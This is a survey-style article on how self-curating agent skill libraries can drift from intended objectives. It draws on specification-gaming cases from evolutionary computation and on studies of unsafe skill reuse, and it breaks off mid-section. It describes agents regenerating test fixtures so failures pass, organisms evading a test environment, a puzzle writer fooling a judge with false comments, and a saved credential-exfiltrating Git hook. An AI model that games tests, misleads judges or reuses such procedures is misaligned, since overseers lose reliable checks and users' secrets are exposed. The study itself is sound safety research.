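# Objective drift in agents that write and curate their own skill libraries

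## How skill-library agents work and what counts as objective drift

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks over many steps. The model only produces text. The code around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as running commands and opening files. The harness also sends the results back to the model and manages the context window, which is the text the model can read at one time. When a task ends, the harness normally clears the conversation and the working files, so an agent that spent an hour finding out how to deploy a particular website has to work it out again the next time.

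A skill is a saved procedure, usually a text file with optional scripts, that an agent can load and follow on a later task. The skill library is the set of skills the agent keeps from task to task. People write many skills by hand, but some agents now write their own, then revise, merge and delete them with little or no human review. This changes the text the model reads before it acts, but not the model's weights. After some months, most of that text may be the agent's own work. Objective drift is the possibility that this editing leaves the agent's behaviour aimed at something other than what its designers and users wanted.

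*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, defines a skill as a four-part tuple, $S = (C, \pi, T, R)$. The applicability condition $C$ takes the current situation and the goal and returns yes or no. The policy $\pi$ is the instructions or code that pick the next action or call another skill. The termination condition $T$ determines when the skill has finished, and the interface $R$ consists of a name, parameters and a return value. This definition distinguishes skills from tools, plans and memories. A tool is a single operation with no decisions inside it, a plan normally lasts only one session, and a memory records what happened, not how to act. $T$ deserves the most attention for questions about objectives because it defines what counts as done.

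### One turn of the cycle

The earliest example is Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft. In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to the game through a programming interface, so that the model acted by writing short programs. GPT-4 chose each task, such as crafting a stone shovel, and wrote a program for it. The harness ran the program and returned the result, such as a message that two planks were missing or an error because the program had asked for an "acacia axe", which does not exist in Minecraft. The model then rewrote the program and tried again. After each attempt, a separate instance of GPT-4 read the state of the game, judged whether the task was complete and, if not, suggested what to change. After four failed rounds, the agent moved on to another task.

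The harness stored each program that passed in the library, indexed by an embedding of its description. An embedding is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. For each new task, the harness looked up the five skills with the closest descriptions and put them in the prompt. New programs could call old ones, so later skills depended on earlier ones.

Wang and colleagues also ran Voyager without its library. With the library, it reached iron tools after an average of 21 rounds of prompting instead of 29, and it made a diamond tool in one of three runs, compared with none without the library. Stone tools showed no gain, taking 11 rounds with the library and 9 without. The researchers then emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and set it four unfamiliar tasks. It made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, after 19 rounds on average; without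 the library it succeeded in two of three and needed 36. With only three runs per condition, the small differences mean little. A more informative result came from AutoGPT, a rival agent that had failed all four tasks but completed three of them at least once after the researchers gave it Voyager's library. The files alone transferred ability from one agent to another, and presumably they would transfer a bad habit just as well.

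Voyager checked each skill only once, when admitting it to a library that *VOYAGER* describes as "ever-growing", and its method had no step for retiring skills. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents that act in the physical world, finds the same admission-only checking in the robot system ASPIRE, where entries can later become stale, redundant or misleading. Other designs add maintenance. For example, the agent in *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) revises a skill that fails generated tests or gives wrong outputs, merges skills that overlap, and can remove those that keep failing or that nobody uses. In the full cycle, the agent attempts a task, something checks the attempt, and the agent writes a skill. On later tasks, it retrieves the skill, follows it, and revises or retires it.

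### The SKILL.md file

By 2026 most of these skills used a common format, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025 and published as an open standard that December. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description, followed by instructions in prose. At start-up the agent sees only the names and descriptions. If a description seems to fit the task, the agent loads the whole file, and it opens other files in the folder only as needed. Scripts in the folder can run without entering the context window. In the same post, Anthropic hoped that agents would eventually "create, edit, and evaluate Skills on their own".

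Products differ in how much of the skill writing they leave to the agent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a person can invoke a bundled skill that gets a software project running from a clean environment and saves the commands that worked as a new skill. Anthropic says any agent in that project then follows the saved steps instead of working them out again. OpenAI's Codex reads the same format, and OpenAI's *Agent Skills* describes a built-in creator that asks the user what a new skill should do and when it should trigger. Codex can also pick a skill unprompted when the task matches the skill's description, so the wording of that one line largely determines when the skill is used.

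Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, manages its library with much less supervision. Its system prompt instructs it to record any non-trivial workflow. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, it does this after it works out a procedure worth repeating, gets past errors to a working path, or is corrected by a user. By default it creates, patches and deletes skills without approval, though users can turn on a setting that holds every change for review. A background review runs about every ten turns and can rewrite any skill it learns from, including those a person wrote. Nous Research's *Curator* states that a skill unused for 14 days becomes "stale" and that the harness archives it after 30 days, though elsewhere the same page gives 30 and 90 days. A second pass, in which a model merges overlapping skills, is off by default.

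The documentation for OpenClaw, another general-purpose agent, describes two arrangements. In the first, set out in *Skill Workshop*, the agent can only file a proposal, which becomes a live skill when someone applies it. In the second, lessons from background reviews take effect directly unless the user switches to a mode that saves them as drafts. The case for reviewing skills before they take effect is that a skill "changes future behavior", as OpenClaw put it when announcing the feature.

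### The evolutionary vocabulary and its limits

The cycle resembles evolution, and much of the relevant theory comes from evolutionary computation, which improves programs or designs by imitating natural selection. Four terms from that field also apply to skill-library agents.

| Term | In evolution | In the skill cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Offspring differ from their parents through mutation and recombination | The model writes a new skill, patches an old one or merges two |
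| Fitness | Expected number of offspring; in evolutionary computation, a score that the programmer defines | The proxy: a test result, a judge's verdict or a usage count |
| Selection | Fitter variants leave more descendants | The agent or harness keeps some skills and drops others |
| Inheritance | Offspring receive copies of their parents' genes | The file persists, and the next edit starts from it |

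The intended objective is what designers and users want the agent to achieve, whether or not any score captures it. The proxy is the measurable score, test or judgment that stands in for that objective. In some systems the proxy is explicit. *Selm* (2026) tests each candidate library on a fixed set of selection tasks, with the model frozen, before admitting the update. It also caps the number of skills, retires any skill whose measured utility falls below a threshold and blocks a retired skill from returning under the same name. Hermes automatically retires skills that go unused, regardless of whether they work. A skill that produces wrong results every week therefore outlasts a correct one that the agent needs twice a year, unless the background review or the user intervenes.

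Later versions of a skill can also inherit mistakes from earlier ones. In *Agent Skills Under Change*, Yuan, Jia and colleagues (2026) applied four streams of 16 successive updates to a skill's stored state, with a model rewriting the whole state each time. In one stream, a single error entered at step 8, persisted through step 15 and was saved in the checkpoint meant for undoing mistakes. This error accounted for all eight failures among the 64 states. A method that edited only the affected parts, checked the result and restored verified checkpoints had no failures.

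The analogy fails in at least three ways. Genetic mutation occurs regardless of what an organism needs, whereas a language model reads the error message, and sometimes the test itself, and writes an edit intended to make the failure go away. This makes improvement much faster, but the model can also notice on a first reading a weakness in the test that blind mutation might take thousands of generations to hit.

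Evolution also works on populations, whereas a typical skill-library agent has one library with one line of descent. A poor skill that enters the library has no rival version to displace it. One exception is *OpenKAGE* (2026), in which a group of agents can retrieve and run exact copies of one another's skills, though only a skill's author may revise or retire it.

Skills can be inspected, removed or restored at will, which a species cannot do with its traits. Hermes, from Nous Research, has an archive, a ledger of every change and a command that reverses a single edit. Drift in a skill library should therefore be far easier to undo than drift in a gene pool or a model's weights, provided someone notices it.

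### Defining objective drift, and testing for it

Objective drift is a lasting change in what an agent's behaviour aims at, away from the intended objective. To count as drift, the change must be carried by the agent's skills, goals or code. Behaviour "aims at" an outcome if it keeps producing that outcome as circumstances vary, whether or not the agent has desires or consciousness.

In a hypothetical example, an agent maintains a small company's billing software. The intended objective is correct invoices, and the proxy is a suite of tests. Each test runs the software on a sample order and compares the invoice with a stored copy that somebody once approved. A change to the rounding code breaks nine tests. The agent finds that the testing tool has a command to regenerate the stored copies from the software's current output. It runs the command, all the tests pass, and it saves a skill: when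 invoice tests fail, regenerate the stored copies, rerun the suite, and stop when everything passes.

A human reviewer might well approve this, because developers need the same command to refresh the copies after they redesign the invoice on purpose. But this skill refreshes the copies first whenever a test fails, whatever the cause, so the tests then compare the software's output with its own earlier output. Suppose the pass rate rises from 94% to 100% over two months, while an accountant's hand checks, which the agent cannot access, find 97 of 100 invoices correct at the start and 81 of another 100 correct at the end.

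Those two lines moving apart are the main test. Let $L_0$ be the library at the start and $L_t$ the library after $t$ rounds of changes. Let $P$ be the proxy score and $I$ a separate measure of the intended objective that the agent can neither see nor optimise against. Keep the model, the harness and the environment fixed, begin each trial in a fresh conversation, and look for

$$P(L_t) \geq P(L_0) \quad \text{while} \quad I(L_t) < I(L_0).$$

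The controls matter as much as the inequality. Testing the agent in fresh conversations shows that the change is lasting. If the agent goes back to repairing the rounding code when the tasks are rerun without the suspect skill, that skill was responsible for the change.

Even a clear divergence can result from overfitting rather than drift. Skills may fit the visible tests so closely that they fail on anything else, even though the agent's aim hasn't changed. To tell the two apart, a tester needs a task that the agent can do properly and on which the proxy and the objective conflict. In the billing case, the tester might plant an error in the stored copy, so that only a wrong invoice passes, and tell the agent about it. An agent that was only overfitted should still produce the right invoice or fail in varied ways, while an agent with a drifted skill will reliably do whatever passes the test.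 This method might miss an agent that revises its own goals, because such an agent could drift from both the proxy and the intended objective.

Objective drift also requires an intended measure that starts high enough to fall. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a run in which an agent made 847 proposals and accepted 57 changes to its skills, yet never succeeded at the target task in 486 attempts. Humans made 113 repairs to the harness during the run. The number of accepted changes would have suggested steady progress, but it was a worthless indicator of success at the task. It would be a stretch to call this drift, because success started at zero and stayed there.

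### What objective drift is not

Loss of competence, in which the agent still pursues the right objective but does it worse, is most often mistaken for objective drift. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) finds that skills fail when the agent retrieves the wrong one, uses it in the wrong context or follows it too rigidly. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which skills curated by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. In the extreme case, which some researchers call library drift, an agent does worse with its library than with none. To distinguish loss of competence from objective drift, researchers can run the same tasks with and without the skill and score both the proxy and the intended objective. If the agent has lost competence, both scores usually fall. *Beyond Gain* (2026) points out that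 the difference between the two runs is not enough by itself, because a skill adds nothing either when the model has outgrown it or when the model can't do the task even with the skill. The success rate without the skill shows which case applies. Loss of safe behaviour needs separate tests, because an agent can stop asking before it deletes files while still pursuing the right objective competently.

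A skill can also fail without being edited, because web addresses move, software packages drop old functions and login methods change. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this "skill drift" in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*. The name is confusing here because the environment changes, not the skill file. Their system, SkillGuard, extracts a skill's "contracts", the assumptions about the environment that must hold for the procedure to work. The hard part is separating these from incidental mentions. An outdated version number, for example, is harmless in a comment but not in an installation command. SkillGuard then checks only the contracts against known changes or live sources.

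Fan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 880 pairs of skills and environmental changes, 599 of which were controls where nothing relevant had changed. Simple probes that checked every address and version raised false alarms 40% of the time. SkillGuard raised none on the controls, but the trade-off was that it caught only 76% of known breakages, even with the best model. Its warnings also made repair easier. A model told which assumption had failed fixed the skill in one round 78% of the time, against 10% for a model told only that the skill was stale. Updating skills without such help is hard. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) studies skills tied to particular software repositories as new releases make them obsolete, and the best of six agents scored only 69.7% at updating them.

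To separate staleness from objective drift, a tester can run the unchanged skill in a copy of the old environment. A stale skill will work again there, but one that has drifted, like the invoice skill, will be as bad as before. Yuan and colleagues offer a complementary check for skills that an agent has since updated. They pair each environmental change with "affected" tasks, which need a new procedure, and "protected" tasks, which do not. They score an update on whether the affected tasks recover, the protected ones still work, the agent obeys the current rules and the required output exists, and a zero on any one makes the whole result zero. The protected tasks deserve particular attention because their requirements have not changed, so the change in environment can't explain why they start to fail after an edit. Staleness can also lead to drift, since an agent might learn to regenerate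 the answers when a test breaks because the world has changed.

An agent can also wander from its objective within one long conversation without changing its library. *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026) gave Codex, running a small model, a code-auditing skill and scored the result against 24 fixed checks. The agent passed in 8 of 10 runs with about 11,000 characters of surrounding text, but in 3 of 10 with about 299,000 characters of relevant material. The skill and the task were the same in both conditions. Clearing the conversation and trying again with the same library is both the remedy and the test. If the behaviour recovers, the library was not at fault. But if the agent saved a skill while it was wandering, the lapse may have become permanent, and only a comparison of the library before and after will show it.

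The remaining possibility is chance. In population genetics, "genetic drift" is change in how common a variant is because of which individuals happen to reproduce, without selection. In the simplest model, where each of $N$ individuals carries one copy of a gene and a share $p$ of them carries the variant, the variance of that share after one generation is $p(1-p)/N$, so chance has the largest effect in small populations. A single skill library is in effect a population of one. An edit that makes no difference to the proxy, such as a reordered step or a dropped caveat, spreads to the whole population as soon as the agent saves it. Many such edits could change a library a great deal by chance alone.

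Distinguishing random change from objective drift takes several copies of the agent that start from the same library and run separately on the same tasks. Random changes should move the copies in different directions, while a flawed proxy should move most of them in the same direction. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), six models rewrote skills without any feedback and all six lost performance, which is hard to attribute to chance. A shared direction doesn't prove that the proxy is at fault, though, because copies of one model also share its writing habits. Another set of copies that ignore the proxy and accept edits by coin toss would show how far those habits alone move a library. The user of a single deployed agent can't make either comparison, because there is only one library and one history to examine.

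## How evolutionary search exploits a badly written objective

A flawed proxy can push a skill library steadily in one direction even if neither the agent nor anyone else wants that. The best evidence that this drift doesn't require bad intent comes from evolutionary computation, where researchers have observed it since at least 1994 in programs far too simple to intend anything.

An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidates, such as robot designs or short programs, copies the high scorers with small random changes, discards the rest and repeats the process for many generations. The score comes from a fitness function and is the algorithm's only information about what the programmer wanted. If a candidate that does the job and one that only satisfies the fitness function both score 0.9, the algorithm makes the same number of copies of each.

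A specification exploit is a candidate solution that scores well on the proxy objective without doing what the objective's designers intended. An agent that uses such exploits to raise its score is reward hacking.

Selection doesn't distinguish honest solutions from exploits, but exploits gain an advantage because they are often easier to find and often score higher. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected stories from researchers in the field and concluded that using a loophole is often "functionally simpler" than achieving the desired result. Random search tends to find a loophole first if more of the possible designs lead to it. One of the collected stories shows the same effect with a legitimate solution. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the wiring of small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. The textbook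 solution needs a delicate balance between the wheels, so very few of the possible wirings produce it. Far more wirings make the robot spin in loops that carry it towards the light, and many of the evolved robots did this.

An exploit that breaks the scoring can get the maximum score at once, while a legitimate solution to a hard problem usually falls a little short of it.

### Exploits in simulated creatures and repaired programs

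In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks driving their joints. Each creature's fitness was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but he got tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over, and some somersaulted to get further. To stop this, he had to let each creature settle before the simulation started rewarding movement.

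Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping creatures. His first fitness function measured the highest point that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced a motionless tower, whose centre of gravity was high to begin with. His second measured how high a creature raised the block that had started lowest, and some scores improved nearly tenfold. When Krcah watched the creatures, he saw a long pole with a few heavy blocks on top. Instead of jumping, it kicked its foot off the ground, toppled head first and swung the foot into the air. Anyone who read only the scores would have thought the new measure worked very well.

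Automatic program repair is the work closest to what coding agents do. GenProg evolves patches for faulty software, and its fitness function is the number of tests the patched program passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a patch that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Another project limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

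In a third experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once. The researchers read the programs and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks whenever the files were missing. This resembles the billing agent that regenerates its stored invoices. The deletion also gave perfect scores to other candidates that had not touched the files. If a skill did the same to an agent's tests, every skill admitted while the tests were broken would need retesting, even after the skill that broke them was deleted.

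In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The fitness function rewarded low mechanical stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. He expected a long search, but solutions with near-perfect scores appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He could find no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the physics simulator and found that a large enough force overflowed the memory set aside for the number and was recorded as zero. The evolved controllers exploited this error by braking violently enough to cause the overflow.

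### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Charles Ofria's experiment is the most worrying for anyone who relies on testing. He worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves inside a computer, and gave them no target to reach. Organisms that copied themselves faster left more descendants, and those that performed certain computing tasks ran faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms come to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to prevent any mutation that made them copy faster. Whenever an organism mutated, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

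Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise, which the test should have made impossible. Ofria eventually realised that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared. They did not need to understand that they were in a test for this to happen. Mutants that copied quickly everywhere failed the test and died, while those that copied quickly except on the test inputs passed and multiplied.

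Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. That helped, but the organisms kept getting faster because some now performed the speed-boosting tasks only part of the time. An organism that did them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could then run faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing, during normal running, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

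A library that checks each skill only once, when it is added, as Voyager's did, is vulnerable to the same failure. Varying the test inputs should help, but Ofria's experience suggests that monitoring how a skill performs in use is harder to exploit.

### The oscillator that became a radio

Physical hardware can offer loopholes that no simulator contains. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. Oscillators normally use a capacitor to keep time, and this one had to do without. The fitness function was

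$$\text{fitness} = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\right)$$

where $a$ is the strength of the output signal, $f$ its average frequency and $k$ a constant. The fraction compares the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over two milliseconds, so a steady signal gives 1. The expression in brackets is largest when the frequency reaches its target of 25,000 cycles per second. Below 60 cycles per second only $a$ counted, so that the hum of the British mains supply, at 50, could not pass for oscillation.

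The term $a$ rewarded any signal, including noise. Layzell had found it necessary because earlier runs rewarded only real oscillation. Transistors almost never oscillate by chance, so the search had nothing to improve on.

Half of the 20 runs produced genuine oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was faint and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, using the circuit board's copper tracks as an aerial. The radio signal was steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. Layzell had guarded against mains hum but not radio interference. In an earlier experiment, he found circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope, because they had come to depend on an electrical path through it.

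Rewarding noise made the search possible but also created the loophole. Full success on a hard task is often too rare to select on, so designers of proxies give credit for partial progress, which is easier to fake. The same trade-off applies to a skill library that gives credit for each test passed or each time the agent uses a skill.

### From 5 exploits in 100 to half the library

Even a small number of exploits among the candidates can do a lot of harm. In a made-up example, an agent has written 100 candidate skills. Five of them exploit the test, scoring 1.0 with a true value of 0. The other 95 have scores equal to their true values, evenly spread from 0.4 to 0.8. The mean score is 0.62 and the mean true value is 0.57.

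The agent keeps the ten skills with the highest scores, which are all five exploits and the five best honest skills. The share of exploits therefore rises from 5% to 50%. The mean score rises to about 0.90, but the mean true value falls to about 0.40. The selection looks successful in the agent's records, even though picking ten skills at random would have produced a better library.

The damage depends on how strict the selection is:

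| Skills kept | Share of exploits | Mean score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 5% | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Top 50 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Top 20 | 25% | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Top 10 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Top 5 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Keeping the best half improves the library because it removes many weak honest skills. When only the top 20 are kept, this gain almost disappears, and stricter selection makes the library worse than it was at the start. The mean score rises in every row of the table, even as the library gets worse.

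The result also depends on the exploits outscoring the honest skills. If the five exploits scored 0.7 instead of 1.0, they would all miss the top ten, and the mean true value would rise to 0.78. Exploits are dangerous when they reach the top of the scale, as GenProg's empty list and Feldt's zero force did.

### The Price equation

The Price equation, named after George Price, is a standard tool in biology for splitting the change in the average value of a trait in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Economists have also used it to model the evolution of firms, according to *The generalized Price equation* (2020).

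Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. For a skill library, let $q_i$ be the share of the old library that skill $i$ makes up, and $z_i$ its true value. Let $q_i'$ be the share of the new library that descends from skill $i$, and $z_i'$ the average true value of those descendants. The label $i$ always refers to the ancestor, even if later edits have turned the skill into something quite different. The change in the average is $\sum q_i' z_i' - \sum q_i z_i$. Adding and subtracting $\sum q_i' z_i$ gives

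$$\Delta \bar{z} = \sum (q_i' - q_i)\, z_i + \sum q_i' (z_i' - z_i).$$

If $w_i = q_i'/q_i$ is the relative fitness of skill $i$, meaning how much its share grows or shrinks, the same equation becomes

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \text{Cov}(w, z) + \text{E}(w\, \Delta z).$$

The first term, selection, is positive if valuable skills tend to leave more copies and negative if worthless ones do. The second, transmission, is the average change in value between a skill and its descendants. Frank (2011) points out in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* that a parent that leaves few offspring contributes little to this term. A skill that the agent drops contributes nothing.

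In the example, each surviving skill goes from one hundredth of the library to one tenth, so its relative fitness $w$ is 10, and each rejected skill has a fitness of 0. The covariance between $w$ and the true value $z$ is the mean of $wz$ minus the product of their means, which is 0.396 − 1 × 0.57, or about −0.17. The agent copies the survivors unchanged, so the transmission term is zero and selection accounts for the whole loss. If $z$ is the score instead of the true value, the selection term is about +0.28.

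Selection works as intended among the honest skills, raising their mean true value from 0.60 to 0.79. But their share of the library falls from 95% to 50%, which outweighs the gain. Their contribution to the library's mean true value drops from 0.57 (0.95 × 0.60) to about 0.40 (0.50 × 0.79).

The transmission term matters once the agent starts to edit. Suppose it rewrites the ten survivors and copies the trick from the exploits into two of the honest skills, whose true value drops to zero. Transmission then adds about −0.16, and the mean true value falls to 0.24 while the mean score rises to 0.94. If instead a reviewer catches the five exploits and repairs them to a true value of 0.6 each, transmission is +0.30, which more than offsets the loss from selection. Random mutation rarely makes such repairs, but a language model with information about which skills are faulty might. The editing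 step is therefore either the best defence against exploits or the quickest way for them to spread.

Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, following Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, dismiss the equation as a mathematical tautology. Van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Frank replies that he used the word "tautology" first, and that plenty of useful mathematics rewrites a quantity in a more revealing form. He accepts that the equation can't be used to follow a population through many rounds of selection without further assumptions.

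The equation can't predict whether a skill library will drift, but it can show whether a loss came from choosing the wrong skills or from spoiling good ones. These two problems call for different repairs. Using the equation requires a record of which skill descended from which, and a measure of true value that doesn't come from the proxy. The ledger of changes that Hermes keeps could supply the record, but the measure is much harder to get.

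### What foundation models add

The cases so far involved blind mutation, whereas an agent that writes its own skills relies on a foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data such as text from the internet. Such a model encodes some information about what people want, so one might hope that it would not exploit an absurd loophole.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues against that hope. It is a sequel to the 2018 collection, and Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both. It contains 26 first-hand accounts from across machine learning, 16 of them new and the rest from interviews, blog posts and published papers. The paper separates exploits of a faulty reward, which designers usually fix by changing the reward, from exploits of a loosely built environment, which they fix by closing the loophole. Sims's falling creatures are an example of the first kind, and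 Feldt's braking software is an example of the second. The paper's main claim about foundation models is that they can "supercharge" both kinds, partly because a model that knows more can find more ways to score well, and partly because developers now use models as judges, which the search can also fool.

The case closest to a skill library is ACES, which builds an archive of programming puzzles. One language model writes a puzzle and its solution to fit a target set of skills, such as recursion or string manipulation, and the system runs the code to check it. A second model then reads the code and labels the skills the puzzle requires, and the system files the puzzle in the archive by those skills. ACES aims to have a puzzle for every combination of skills.

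In one experiment, the researchers started the archive with only three puzzles. The writer began to put a comment at the top of its code claiming that the puzzle required demanding skills, when the code was simple and had nothing to do with them. The labeller repeated the comment instead of analysing the code. Most of the archive filled up, and the system seemed to have produced a wide range of sophisticated puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeller only the code, without comments.

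Dharna and colleagues describe the writer as lying, but it need not have intended to deceive. A model asked for a puzzle about tree traversal might well begin its code with a comment saying the puzzle is about tree traversal, then write something easier. The archive kept whatever the labeller accepted, so the process needed no more intent than Ofria's organisms had. The exploit takes a different form from the older cases because random changes to code would almost never produce a persuasive English sentence, whereas a language model writes one without being asked. Every SKILL.md file opens with a description, and in a self-written library the same model writes both the description and the procedure. If another model reads both before deciding which skills to keep, a flattering description can mislead it as the comment misled the labeller in ACES. Hiding the description from the judge is an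 easy precaution.

ACES shows that foundation models introduce new exploits, but not that they introduce more of them. The nearest thing to a comparison is a study of the dungeon game NetHack, in which Martin Klissarov and colleagues used a language model's judgments of progress to train an agent. The environment recorded the agent reaching a character called the Oracle in 40% of attempts. The agent had in fact stayed on the first level and eaten a yellow mold, which makes the player hallucinate and see monsters with random appearances. The environment recorded a success when one of the monsters eventually looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick. The researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had led their agent to explore more of the game, which is plausible, but the evidence is one comparison in one game.

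Some exploits have reappeared in a new form. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs to solve mathematical problems, produced code that found the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make it easier to match. GenProg had used much the same exploit when it deleted the target files. A useful test would give both kinds of search the same flawed objective and count how many candidates each needs to produce one that exploits the flaw. None of the accounts in either collection reports such a test.

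### How often exploits occur

These collections of anecdotes also can't be used to estimate how common exploits are. Lehman and colleagues asked mailing lists for stories and picked 32 from 90 submissions, calling the result a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, especially if the behaviour could seem unsafe. Both methods are good for finding exploits, but nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. Bird and Layzell come closest to giving a rate, with 10 real oscillators from 20 runs, but they don't say how many of the other runs produced radios.

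The published record is also biased in the other direction. Researchers usually fix the fitness function, rerun the experiment and publish only the version that worked, so many exploits go unreported. Others are never noticed. In the cases above, somebody watched a video, read the code or connected an oscilloscope, often because a score looked too good. An exploit that raised the score by a believable amount might not have prompted anyone to check.

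The researchers who collected these cases reply that such behavior is routine. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception", and they suggest measuring it by surveying researchers. Dharna and colleagues call creativity and even mischief "the rule and not the exception" for AI agents. The best argument for this view is that quite different methods arrive at the same tricks. One search for varied gaits produced a six-legged robot that walked upside down on its elbows, and another, using a different learning method, produced a humanoid that slid along on its hips. This is good evidence that the loopholes come from the tasks rather than from any one algorithm. The researchers add that experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that most runs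 exploit them.

Even if exploits are rare, an agent that writes many skills is likely to produce at least one. Suppose one candidate skill in 1,000 exploits the test, and each candidate is independent of the others. An agent that writes 100 skills then has about a 10% chance of producing at least one exploit. If it writes 5,000, the chance is above 99%, and an exploit with a perfect score will survive almost any cut based on score. The important measure for a library is therefore the share of exploits among the skills the agent keeps. Measuring this share requires inspecting the skills kept in many complete runs, including uneventful ones, as some recent tests of coding agents have begun to do.

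## How one unsafe success becomes a reusable skill

A harmful procedure in a skill library does no further damage until the agent uses it again. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how often that happens by giving agents harmful tasks, letting them write skills from the results, and checking whether the harm came back when nobody had asked for it. They call this failure "skill misevolution", a narrower form of Shao and colleagues' "misevolution", in which self-improvement leads an agent to unintended or harmful behaviour.

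An unsafe success causes harm on a later task only if the agent writes the harmful procedure into a skill, retrieves that skill on the later task, and follows it even though the task is harmless. A library can therefore be full of unsafe skills and still cause no harm if the agent never retrieves them.

One case involves a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a developer does something in Git, the usual system for tracking changes to code. A user asked Claude Code to write a hook that collected the project's local settings, which often include passwords, and sent them to an address described as the team's. The user also asked the agent to save this as the standard convention. The agent wrote the hook whether or not it had a skill library. Without a library, the procedure was lost when the harness cleared the session, but when the agent had one, a skill-writing method called AutoSkill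 saved the procedure under a name that suggested routine configuration syncing.

Eighteen tasks later, a new session called for the standard Git hooks for a fresh copy of a project, including the "house config-sync". The agent without a library wrote a hook that copied template files on the same machine. The agent with the library retrieved the saved skill and wrote a hook that sent the settings off the machine. Both completed the task, so a check of usefulness alone would have scored them equally. A judge model gave the skill the worst possible score for unsafe content, but also rated it as something that only a security-minded reviewer would question.

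### An experiment that clears everything except the library

Each episode of the experiment had 21 tasks in seven blocks of three. The first, third and fifth blocks contained malicious tasks, while the second, fourth and sixth contained harmless tasks with similar tools and wording. After each of these six blocks, the skill-writing method updated the library:

$$L_{t+1} = \mathcal{E}(L_t, Q_t, \mathcal{T}_t)$$

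Here $L_t$ is the library before the update, $Q_t$ the three tasks in the block, $\mathcal{T}_t$ the record of what the agent did on them, and $\mathcal{E}$ the skill-writing method. The seventh block, $P$, was the new session, in which the agent attempted three harmless tasks with the final library, $L_7$.

The test harness, SkillMisevo-Gym, started every task in a new container, an isolated software environment, with a new conversation. It discarded the files and chat history afterwards, so in the new session any effect of earlier tasks had to come through the library. An episode shows skill misevolution if

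$$\text{Auth}(L_7) \;\wedge\; \exists q \in P : \text{Ret}(q, L_7) \wedge \text{Harm}(q, L_7) > \text{Harm}(q, L_0).$$

$\text{Auth}(L_7)$ holds if the final library contains an unsafe skill, and $\text{Ret}(q, L_7)$ holds if the agent retrieves one on task $q$. $\text{Harm}$ is 1 if the agent completes a harmful objective and 0 otherwise. The condition requires at least one harmless task on which the agent retrieves an unsafe skill and does harm that it would not have done with the original library, $L_0$.

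SkillMisevo-Bench has 25 episodes and 525 tasks, of which 225 are malicious, 225 are harmless learning tasks and 75 belong to new sessions. In eight episodes, the malicious tasks attach a harmful procedure to an ordinary label such as "monitoring". In another eight, the same kind of automation has safe and unsafe versions, and the skill may lose the limits that separate them. The other nine use a chain of steps, such as collecting, processing and sending data, but the harmless tasks need only some of those steps. An automated attack tool found these patterns by searching for pairs of tasks in which the failure occurred. The benchmark can therefore show what agents do in situations known to be risky, but not how common those situations are.

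### All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills

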